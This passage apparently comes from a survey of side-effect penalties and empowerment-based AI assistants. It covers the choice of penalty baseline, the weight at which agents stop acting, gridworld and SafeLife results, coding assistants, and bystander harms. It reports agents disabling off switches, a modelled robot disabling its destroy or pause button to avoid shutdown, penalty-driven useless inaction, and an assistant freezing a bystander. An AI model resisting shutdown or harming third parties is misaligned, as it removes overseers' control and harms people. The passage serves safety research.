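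$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\left(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\right)$$

Suppose a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and $\gamma_r$ is 1, so that distance doesn't matter. An action that leaves seven of them reachable gets a penalty of 0.3, and one that leaves two reachable gets a penalty of 0.8.

In one test, a box blocked the way to a goal. The agent could push it into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. Either way, the agent could never restore the exact starting state, so the simple penalty was the same for both routes and the agent took the shorter one. With the relative reachability penalty, it took the longer path.

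Krakovna and colleagues also considered penalising a fall in empowerment. Such a penalty would miss some damage, because an agent that destroyed a vase but saved a dish of sushi might have as many reachable states as before.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, is the method that Turner and colleagues proposed for the factory robot. It replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, often at random, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could earn from the $i$-th of them after taking action $a$. (POWER averages optimal values of the same kind.) The penalty compares each action with the no-op, written $\varnothing$:

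$$d_{AUP}(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Relative reachability penalizes only losses of options. AUP also penalizes gains, even though owners might welcome a more capable robot, to discourage the robot from seeking power by avoiding shutdown. If the owners are about to switch the robot off and it hides, it has more options than if it had done nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues found that, when they compared the agent with one that had never acted, penalties on losses led it to disable its off switch, while penalties on all changes did not. They add that penalizing gains can also discourage desirable changes.

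### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt.

The designer could compare the present with the starting state. The vase was intact at the start, so the agent has a reason to protect it. But the agent also has a reason to prevent any other irreversible change, including changes that people want. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, the belt carried sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent took the sushi away before the customer could eat it.

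Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the vase would also have broken, so once the agent has saved it, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. Offsetting didn't occur when the penalty covered only irreversible losses, because taking the vase off the belt then carried no penalty.

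*Stepwise inaction* compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for just the last step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent is penalized at most once and has no reason to put it back. On its own, this comparison misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing for the last step. Designers therefore simulate the future with and without the latest action, assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards.

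*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) illustrates a remaining gap with a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. Once the car is moving, doing nothing will take it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent is penalised for this predicted accident when it accelerates, whether or not it stops later. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so stopping does not reduce the penalty.

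| Baseline | Unwanted incentive | Penalty for never acting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Prevent changes made by others | Can be positive if the world changes |
| Inaction since the start | Undo its own good work | Zero |
| Stepwise inaction | Let delayed harm happen | Zero |

### The weight at which an agent stops

With either inaction baseline, an agent that never acts receives no penalty. Suppose doing the task earns 1 more than doing nothing and has a penalty of $0.2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Doing the task is then worth $1 - 0.2\beta$ more than doing nothing, so the agent does it when $\beta$ is below 5 and does nothing when $\beta$ is above 5.

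Small penalties can add up. If the agent must take ten steps to get the same reward, and each step has a penalty of 0.05, the penalties total 0.5 before discounting, and the agent stops acting when the weight on them reaches 2. The change is abrupt, as it was with the weight on empowerment in the hall.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a general version for an agent that scores its actions one at a time. Let $U(s,a)$ be the agent's score for action $a$ before any penalty, $a_0$ the baseline action, such as a no-op, and $\Delta(s,a)$ the penalty. If there are finitely many states and actions, and every action except $a_0$ has a positive penalty, the threshold is

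$$\bar\beta = \max_{s,a\neq a_0}\frac{U(s,a) - U(s,a_0)}{\Delta(s,a)}$$

or zero if this is negative. At or above this weight, an agent that breaks ties in favour of $a_0$ takes it in every state. Below it, the agent still acts wherever the gain is large enough compared with the penalty.

The condition that every other action has a positive penalty matters because no weight can deter an agent from an action with zero penalty. With $\gamma_r = 1$, relative reachability penalises only irreversible losses, so an agent can walk around without penalty however large $\beta$ is. With $\gamma_r$ below 1, each step incurs a small penalty because it takes the agent further from some states. AUP penalises almost any movement, and does so more heavily when the discount factor is low, because the auxiliary values then depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings.

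### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. In Options, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner. In Damage, it had to reach the goal without bumping into a person. In Correction, it had to leave its off switch alone, even though this meant never reaching the goal. Offset was the task with the vase on the belt. In Interference, the agent had to let a pallet reach a worker.

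| | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction since the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

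The relative reachability agent used inaction since the start as its baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used stepwise inaction instead and was also penalised for gains in reachability. In the Correction test, the agent was supposed to do nothing and let the shutdown happen, so passivity, which can make an agent useless, made it easier to switch off.

The AUP agents in the table planned nine steps ahead. A version that compared only the next step failed Correction. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The difference is only 1, whereas comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown would give a difference of about 250.

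The penalty weight $\beta$ was 0.67 in these tests. When it was above 1, the agent never reached a goal that ended the episode. All the agent's auxiliary values fall to zero when the episode ends, so the penalty before weighting is exactly 1 and the agent gets $1 - \beta$ for reaching the goal, which is negative when $\beta$ is above 1. In Options, very low weights let the side effects return.

Krakovna and colleagues instead tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each world, and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of both success and safety. This shows that a good weight existed in those worlds, but a designer who could compute the hidden measure would have little need for the penalty.

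### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves through the grid, building or removing patterns, and can disturb other patterns just by coming close. The paper's first agents did well at their tasks but caused large side effects.

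Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary reward taken from a network trained to compress images of the game. Side effects were changes to green patterns unrelated to the task. The table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
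|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

A penalty can therefore reduce damage without making an agent useless, even in a world with billions of states. The higher rewards are surprising, since a penalty can't improve the best possible task performance. Turner and colleagues suggest the penalty may have helped the agents learn faster.

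These agents trained with a weight that rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1. On the first task in the table, a final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving entirely. (These weights are not comparable with 0.67 in the gridworlds, because this version of AUP did not divide the penalty by the total auxiliary value.)

The weight was increased slowly because, if it is too large too soon, the agent has no time to learn a careful way of doing the task and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. A learning agent can therefore end up doing nothing at a weight where a better policy would still be worthwhile, so the calculated threshold is only an upper limit on the weights that work in practice.

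### Tasks that may come later

The penalties so far start from the idea that lost options are bad. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead derive a penalty from the assumption that the agent will get another task in the same environment. If it breaks the vase now, it can't put flowers in it later. They add a reward for being able to do such tasks:

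$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s)$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, which is to reach a particular state. $V_i(s)$ is $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps needed to reach that state from $s$, averaged if the number is uncertain. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends. Before that, it is $1-\gamma$, the chance that the task ends at any given step.

On its own, this reward led the agent to take the sushi, because some future tasks might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give credit for a future task only to the extent that the agent could also have done it after following the baseline policy. In a deterministic world, if the task would take $n$ steps from the agent's state and $n'$ from the baseline state, the credit is the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$. This creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

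They prove that, in a deterministic world, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy. This removes the incentive to interfere, but it also means that an agent with a large enough $\beta$ will do nothing if every way of doing its task sacrifices some of the extra reward.

To avoid this, they chose the largest weight at which the agent still earned the full reward for its current task. A designer can apply this rule without knowing what the side effects are, but still needs somewhere safe to test the weights. When the future-task reward was calculated exactly, the agent caused no side effects in three worlds: one with a vase, one with a box, and one with two boxes and two coins. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state avoided the vase but failed in the other two worlds. Estimating the future-task reward with a neural network was less reliable.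 In a larger world with three boxes, the agent using this estimate averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 without any extra reward.

This method again compares the agent with one that has done nothing since the start, so an agent that opens a door on its way to the shop has a reason to close it, but also a reason to put the rescued vase back. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that many tasks have no finished state to reward, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a new reason to resist shutdown. The reward might also be large enough to outweigh harmful effects of the finished state.

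Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive the weight itself. Their agent starts with only an average $\bar R$ of the rewards its designer might want, and at each step there is a probability $p$ that it learns the true one. Until then, its best policy maximises

$$\bar R(s) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s') - V^*_R(s)\right]$$

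where $s'$ is the state it would have reached by default, and each step of delay multiplies rewards by $(1-p)\gamma$. If the agent expects to learn its goal in about ten steps, $p$ is 0.1 and the weight is 0.11. If $p$ is 0.5, the weight is 1.

A large weight would not usually make this agent do nothing. The default state $s'$ doesn't depend on what the agent does, and the formula has no absolute value, so the agent gains by reaching states that are better for its possible goals. Turner and colleagues compare the agent to an Uber driver who, when he has no passenger, goes where customers are likely to be. Any waiting also ends once the agent learns its goal.

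The derivation therefore supports penalising losses but not gains. It assumes that the agent can't influence when, or whether, it learns the true reward. A real agent might try to prevent a correction, and AUP's penalty for gains was meant to address that danger.

### Finding a weight that works

Suppose an agent can earn 1 by a careful route with a penalty of 0.2, or 1.1 by a harmful shortcut with a penalty of 0.3. It takes the shortcut when the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is below 1, takes the careful route when $\beta$ is between 1 and 5, and does nothing when $\beta$ is above 5. If a designer starts with $\beta$ at 60 and divides by ten until the agent acts, the agent does nothing at 60 and 6, then takes the shortcut at 0.6. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering the weight in fixed steps can always take an agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

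There may also be no weight that makes the agent take the careful route. If the measure barely distinguishes the two routes and gives the shortcut a penalty of 0.21, the careful route beats the shortcut only when $\beta$ is above 10, and at those weights the agent prefers to do nothing.

Lindner and colleagues think this is likely in chaotic environments, where any action can have large effects. Suppose that by moving, the agent alters the weather so much that both routes have an extra penalty of 2. It now takes the shortcut when $\beta$ is below about 0.48 and does nothing above that. An agent that predicts more accurately would have this problem more often, because it would foresee more of the changes its actions cause. One proposed remedy is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, since a storm may be equally likely either way. Lindner and colleagues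 knew of no working version in 2021.

Overman and Bayati adjust the weight while the agent is operating. The designer chooses an acceptable average rate of harm $\alpha$, and after each step the weight changes by

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm at that step, from 0 to 1, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a step with the maximum harm raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. If the agent stops at a weight of 5 and the weight has reached 6, it does nothing for 200 steps and then starts acting again. Penalty-driven inaction is therefore temporary, provided that doing nothing is harmless and the agent has something worth doing.

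Overman and Bayati tested the method on a text adventure game with a language model as the player. Because the game had no "do nothing" action, the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. An agent that always took this action scored 35.0 on average, and one without a penalty scored 54.0 with a violation rate of 21.5 per cent. With a target violation rate of 10 per cent, the calibrated agent scored 49.0 and had an actual rate of 10.9 per cent. This is a much better compromise than stopping, but the method allows harm at the chosen rate, and they say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

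### When doing nothing is dangerous

All of these methods treat inaction as the fallback, which is reasonable for a cleaning robot. But Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing, so a penalty that is too high would lead to an accident.

Even with a moderate penalty weight, comparing an action with doing nothing can fail to penalise side effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

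Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline represents what happens by default, which may not be safe, and that its purpose is to avoid penalizing the agent for events it didn't cause. This explains well what counts as a side effect, but it doesn't make inaction a good choice for an agent whose penalty is too high. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly points out that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not as a standard for how well an agent should perform. An agent that does nothing can therefore get a perfect impact score even when inaction is dangerous, as it is for the driver of a moving car.

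A better default for a car might be to keep following the road, but someone has to specify the default for each kind of task. One suggestion in the comments on Vika's post is to train a less capable policy and use its behaviour as the default. An agent with too high a penalty would then drive like a mediocre driver, which is much safer than not steering at all.

Designers can also rank the objectives instead of combining them in a weighted sum. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes earlier work by Sandhya Saisubramanian and colleagues in which the task comes first and the agent reduces side effects only within an allowed loss of performance. For example, an agent that may lose at most a tenth of its reward can't do nothing when the task is achievable, but it may cause serious damage when avoiding that damage would lose more than a tenth. The 2026 paper reverses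 the order, so that the agent first rules out actions that are unacceptable for the person it looks after. The agent could then end up doing nothing when no acceptable action would complete the task.

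## What does an agent do when the options belong to a human?

A robot that maximises its own options stops acting once it reaches the position that gives it the most options. If it maximises a person's options instead, the person keeps making choices, so a robot that waits may be doing what its designers wanted. The risk is that it keeps open options the person would rather give up.

### From the laws of robotics to moving blocks

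In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself. Their version replaces protection with the person's empowerment, self-preservation with the robot's own empowerment, and obedience with the influence that the person's actions have on the robot. A robot that ignored every command would score zero on this last measure, so the proposal gives the robot a reason to respond to people. The three measures can conflict, for example when a robot has to risk damage to free someone, so a designer still has to rank or weigh them.

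Du and colleagues turned the idea into a learning method and tried it with real users. They add the person's empowerment to whatever reward the robot already has:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(s)$$

The original reward covers general needs, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight on the person's empowerment.

Du and colleagues ran their first test in a small grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person trying to reach a goal. The robot could move the blocks but could not see the goal. They compared it with a robot that guessed the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal.

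| What the robot does | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses between two wrong goals | 92% | 55% |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 90% | 50% |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100% | 100% |

When the right goal was on a short list, the person reached it from the centre in an average of 2.6 steps if the robot guessed the goal, compared with 4.8 if the robot increased their empowerment.

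In the failures, the guessing robot put a block on top of the goal. The person stopped next to it and waited, which gave the robot no new information, so both stayed stuck until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. A robot built to increase the person's empowerment would have moved the block, because the person could then reach another space. Here the robot was paralysed because it was pursuing a goal, and the option-value objective would have ended the paralysis.

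In the second test, people steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing site that varied from game to game. The assistant could override their controls when it rated their action much worse than the best one available. To save computation, it estimated empowerment from how widely the craft's possible end states were spread. It learned to stabilise the craft and helped people land successfully more often, but it did so by sometimes overriding the actions they had just chosen.

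### Influence that the person actually has

Myers, Ellis and colleagues compare a good assistant to a parent who equips a child to make decisions rather than choosing the outcome for them. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), they train the assistant to maximise the person's effective empowerment, the measure of actual influence that Song and colleagues applied to language models. The assistant adds up this influence over all future steps, with a discount factor $\gamma$, so it has a reason to set up situations where the person will have influence later. It estimates the influence with a contrastive method, so it needs no model of the person's goals.

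Myers and colleagues also prove a link between this objective and what the person wants. When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \leq \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the discounted total of effective empowerment, $J$ is the person's average reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose better actions over worse ones. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. But the average is over rewards spread evenly across all possible states, the same assumption of complete ignorance that made counting options reasonable. A person with one definite goal gets no guarantee from it.

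The experiments used the same block world, with up to ten blocks, and the cooking game Overcooked, in which the assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method, although it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The Overcooked scores were as follows.

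| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, an assistant trained with the older method got badly in the way. It relied on an estimate based on the spread of possible end states, which was apparently a poor guide in a larger world.

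The new assistant sometimes helped by waiting. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it let the cook put an onion into an empty pot, then it added one of its own, although another pot was nearly full. It did this because following the cook gave the cook's action more effect. An assistant whose only objective was to finish dishes might have filled the other pot first.

However, effective empowerment can fail to reward useful help. If a cook always makes the same soup in the same way, their actions are completely predictable and carry no information, so their effective empowerment is zero. The assistant gets no reward for making the cook's work easier unless the help also leads them to vary what they do. Myers and colleagues also note that their assistant must be able to observe the person's actions, that it might exploit the objective by restricting what it observes, and that they tested it only with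 simulated people.

### A writing assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis and colleagues base their programming assistant on this link between predictability and influence. If a programmer's next words are easy to predict, the programmer gains little influence by typing them, so the assistant might as well type them instead. Words that are hard to predict probably involve a real choice.

They train the assistant on existing text, without asking anyone to rate its suggestions:

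1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate how probable the text after the cut is, for every possible length.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose probability is above $2^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a threshold chosen by the designer.
4. Train the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.4, each given the text before it. The first three have a combined probability of 0.89, and all four have 0.36. With $\eta = 0.32$, the minimum combined probability is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

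The entropy of the programmer's next words is an upper bound on empowerment, because it limits how much information those words can carry about the later text. When the words are predictable, this bound is low. High entropy doesn't imply high empowerment, though, because unpredictable text can be unimportant. A programmer might give a variable any of twenty names without changing what the program does, and the assistant would stop there too. It might also fill in a predictable line that contains a serious mistake.

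Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with language models acting as the programmer. One model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote training material by attempting 4,138 competitive programming problems. It then worked through 554 new problems, accepting or rejecting the assistant's suggestions and adding a little code of its own each time. It solved 17.6 per cent of these problems with the method's assistant, which was based on Llama-3.1-8B, and 7.0 per cent with the best alternative.

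Suggestions that are short and easy to accept are not necessarily useful. A larger Llama model playing the programmer accepted 54 per cent of the suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens (short pieces of text) and 32 per cent of those from the trained assistant. But it solved only 16 per cent of the problems with the untrained assistant, compared with 28 per cent with the trained one.

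The user study had 18 participants. Each worked alone on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes, then with two assistants in random order, for 15 minutes each. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. The comparison assistant was the same Llama model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
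| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Participants also rated the trained assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61 per cent of the time, but with so few people this could easily be chance. People preferred the trained assistant even though it did less for them. On these averages, each participant accepted about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other assistant's.

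This limited activity is useful because a programmer who accepts a large block of code may then spend a long time finding the one wrong assumption in it. An assistant could ask what the programmer wants, but frequent questions are a nuisance. If it stops instead, the programmer makes the choice by typing, which makes more of the following text predictable and lets the assistant resume. Its inactivity ends when the person acts, unlike that of an agent that has settled. The assistant also can't prevent a choice, since the programmer can ignore any suggestion.

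The study does not show that stopping at every choice is best. In a pilot, participants tended to prefer a threshold of $\eta = 4$, which Ellis and colleagues then used for the main study. This threshold allows any stretch of text with a probability above 1/16, so a training example could include three choices that were each as uncertain as a coin toss. The comparison assistant had received no extra training, so some of the difference may come from the training material and not from where the assistant learned to stop. Other trained assistants were tested only in the simulations. All the tasks were small programming puzzles, where a wrong guess does little harm.

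### One person's options at another's expense

These assistants all help a single person, but homes and hospitals contain several. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander to the block world in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. The assistant maximised the user's empowerment alone. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal and could occupy the same goal square, so both could succeed.

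In the first of four example worlds, a box trapped the user in a corner near a narrow hallway. The assistant, which could push and pull boxes, freed the user by pushing the box into the hallway. This trapped the bystander, and the assistant never pulled the box back. The user would have been equally well off if the assistant had moved out of the way. The assistant's objective did not reward harming the bystander, but it also gave the assistant no reason to choose the harmless option.

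The bystander also lost empowerment when the assistant could only push boxes, and when the assistant had no body and could move any box from a distance. In the last world, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. This probably increased the user's empowerment because a moving bystander can get in the user's way and make the results of the user's actions less predictable. Yang and colleagues tried three other measures of the user's options, including a simple count of reachable states, and the bystander was worse off with all of them.

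They then varied the positions of the goals and of a key each person had to collect first. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of 110 layouts, and in the other four the goal was in the hallway. Because all these layouts had the same hallway, they show that the problem doesn't depend on where people want to go, but not that it is nearly universal. In 400 random layouts, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. Assistants that worked towards the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment even more often, in 49 to 96 per cent of cases, so ignoring bystanders is a general danger of serving one person.

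Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. Suppose the assistant blocks a passage two more times per episode than a comparison assistant would, and the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits each time. If the other differences in the assistant's behaviour gain the bystander at most 0.8 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits overall. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't predict when an assistant will learn to block passages.

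The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only them. In one example layout, both people still did better than with an assistant that moved at random. Whether the user's loss is a fault depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve. Someone who buys a robot may expect it to serve only them, but others in the household may reasonably expect that it won't lock them in.

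The joint objective is also hard to apply to a crowd, because the assistant has to know what every bystander can do. Since the objective adds up people's empowerment in bits, it would let one person lose all of theirs if another gained enough. Someone could also deliberately build a harmful assistant. Myers and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of the objective produces an agent that minimises a person's empowerment, and that a politician might use such an agent against opponents.

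### Counting goals that people can attain

Heitzig and Potham start from a different measure of what a person can do. A goal $g$ is a set of states that the person might want to bring about, and their capability to attain it from state $s$ is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(It is zero if the world has ended without the goal being attained.) This is the probability that the person attains the goal, reduced by a factor of $\gamma_h$ for each step it takes. The person's power in bits is then

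$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If a person can attain any of eight goals immediately and with certainty, their power is 3 bits, the same value that empowerment gives. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham prove that seven conditions on how to combine the capabilities lead to this logarithmic form, and they recommend $\zeta = 2$. They chose the formula for each capability partly for its simplicity.

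Unlike channel capacity, which measures whether actions have recognisable effects, this measure of power depends on whether people can get what they want. Suppose a person can toss a gold coin or a silver coin, and the four possible results are four possible goals. The choice of coin is always visible in the result, so the person's empowerment is 1 bit. But they can attain each goal only half the time, so their power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2)$, or 0 bits.

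The new measure also depends on a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, including their mistakes and their expectations of others, whereas channel capacity assumes that the person could use every option perfectly. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with $\zeta = 1$, their measure is at least as large as channel capacity for a perfectly rational person who makes a single choice. They conjecture that similar results hold for sequences of choices. The bound does not hold for people who make mistakes.

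When several people are involved, the robot combines their power as follows:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula favours the people with the least power. Suppose $\xi = 1$ and two people have 1 bit each. Each contributes 0.5, so the sum is 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person contributes 1 and the other still contributes more than 0, so the sum rises above 1 and $P$ falls, however much power the other person gains. With $\xi = 3$ and eight people who have 1 bit each, no gain for seven of them can make up for the eighth dropping to 0.

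This addresses the problem with adding up bits. A robot with this objective would have a strong reason to leave the bystander in the hallway a way out, but Heitzig and Potham have not tested the objective in such a world. They also suggest using the measure as a limit, so that the robot would serve its owner in the ordinary way but rule out actions that reduce everyone's combined power in the long run.

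### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham work out how such a robot would behave in a few very simple situations. In the first, it decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes chooses wrongly. The person picks the option they want with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of options and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose. They prove that the best number is approximately

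$$k^* \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

For a person with $\beta = 2$, and with $\zeta = 2$, this is about six options.

| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the one they want | 100% | 88% | 60% | 28% | 7% |
| Channel capacity in bits | 0 | 1 | 2.58 | 4.32 | 6.64 |
| Power in bits | 0 | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.65 | −1.05 |

A robot that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options. The new measure limits the number of options because those a person can't reliably use add little and make the others harder to pick. The exact limit depends on the assumption that people are as likely to pick an absurd option by mistake as a reasonable one.

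The next situation concerns irreversible orders. A person wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer with probability 0.1 each time. The robot can commit itself to acting after a certain number of matching answers, and it starts again if the answers differ. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, the results are:

| Matching answers required | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the robot finally does the right thing | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
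| Person's capability after discounting | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 |

The robot does best with two answers from the person, so it asks for confirmation once and then obeys. A third answer would prevent a few more mistakes, but the added delay would outweigh that benefit. A robot that never obeyed would leave the person unable to attain either A or B, so their capability would be zero. Unlike an agent that refuses to commit in order to keep its own options, this robot counts an option only if the person could get it.

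The capability formula is exact for this toy case, but Heitzig and Potham found the general pattern partly by numerical calculation. The result also assumes that the robot cares only about the person's current power. Heitzig and Potham note that carrying out an irreversible order removes the person's power to reverse it, which gives a more patient robot a further reason to delay. The proposition does not determine how often such a robot would ask.

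The robot would also make binding promises about its own behaviour. Suppose it always opens a gate when someone rings a bell. A visitor who doesn't know this may never ring the bell, so telling them makes more goals attainable. Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot which maximises the measure perfectly does at least as well by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway. The proof covers a single, perfectly rational person who believes the robot's commitments and whose goals don't concern the commitment itself. In practice, the robot would be able to announce only part of a complicated plan.

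An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gives the robot a more direct incentive to make commitments. It models people as expecting the worst action that the robot has not ruled out, so ruling out actions increases their estimated ability to reach goals. Heitzig and Potham admit that they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism.

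### Pausing and destroying the robot

The case that matters most for safety has two buttons. One pauses the robot until the person presses it again, and the other destroys the robot. The robot can enable or disable either button. Each working button gives the person 1 more bit of power because it adds a choice. But without the robot's help, the person's power in the rest of their life falls by $d$.

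When the person's power is large, the robot leaves the pause button working approximately when

$$p\,\gamma_r\,d < 1$$

where $p$ is the chance at each step that the person will press it and $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor. If the robot's help is worth 10 bits and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, the robot allows pausing as long as it expects a pause less than about 10 per cent of the time. A numerical simulation puts the limit at about one in eleven.

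Leaving the destroy button enabled is much harder to justify because the loss is permanent. In the same example, with a 5 per cent chance of a pause, the robot disables the destroy button under the approximation if it thinks the person has more than about a one in a thousand chance of pressing it at any step. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most combinations of values the robot allows pausing but prevents its own destruction. This conclusion rests on approximations and simulations of one small model, so it is not a general theorem.

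It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the more useful the robot is, the more readily it disables the pause button. If its help were worth 50 bits, it would do so once it expected people to pause it more than about 2 per cent of the time. The robot is also most likely to disable the destroy button when people most want to use it, perhaps because they have discovered a fault in the robot. Its reasoning assumes that it helps people, which they may have come to doubt.

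Heitzig and Potham also expect, though they haven't proved it, that the robot would follow social norms, usually divide resources equally, and withhold dangerous tools from people who would probably harm themselves. They think it might also gain more power for itself than for anyone else, or mislead people about each other's intentions if false beliefs would help those people attain more goals. All of this is still theoretical, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

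### Choices that give up options

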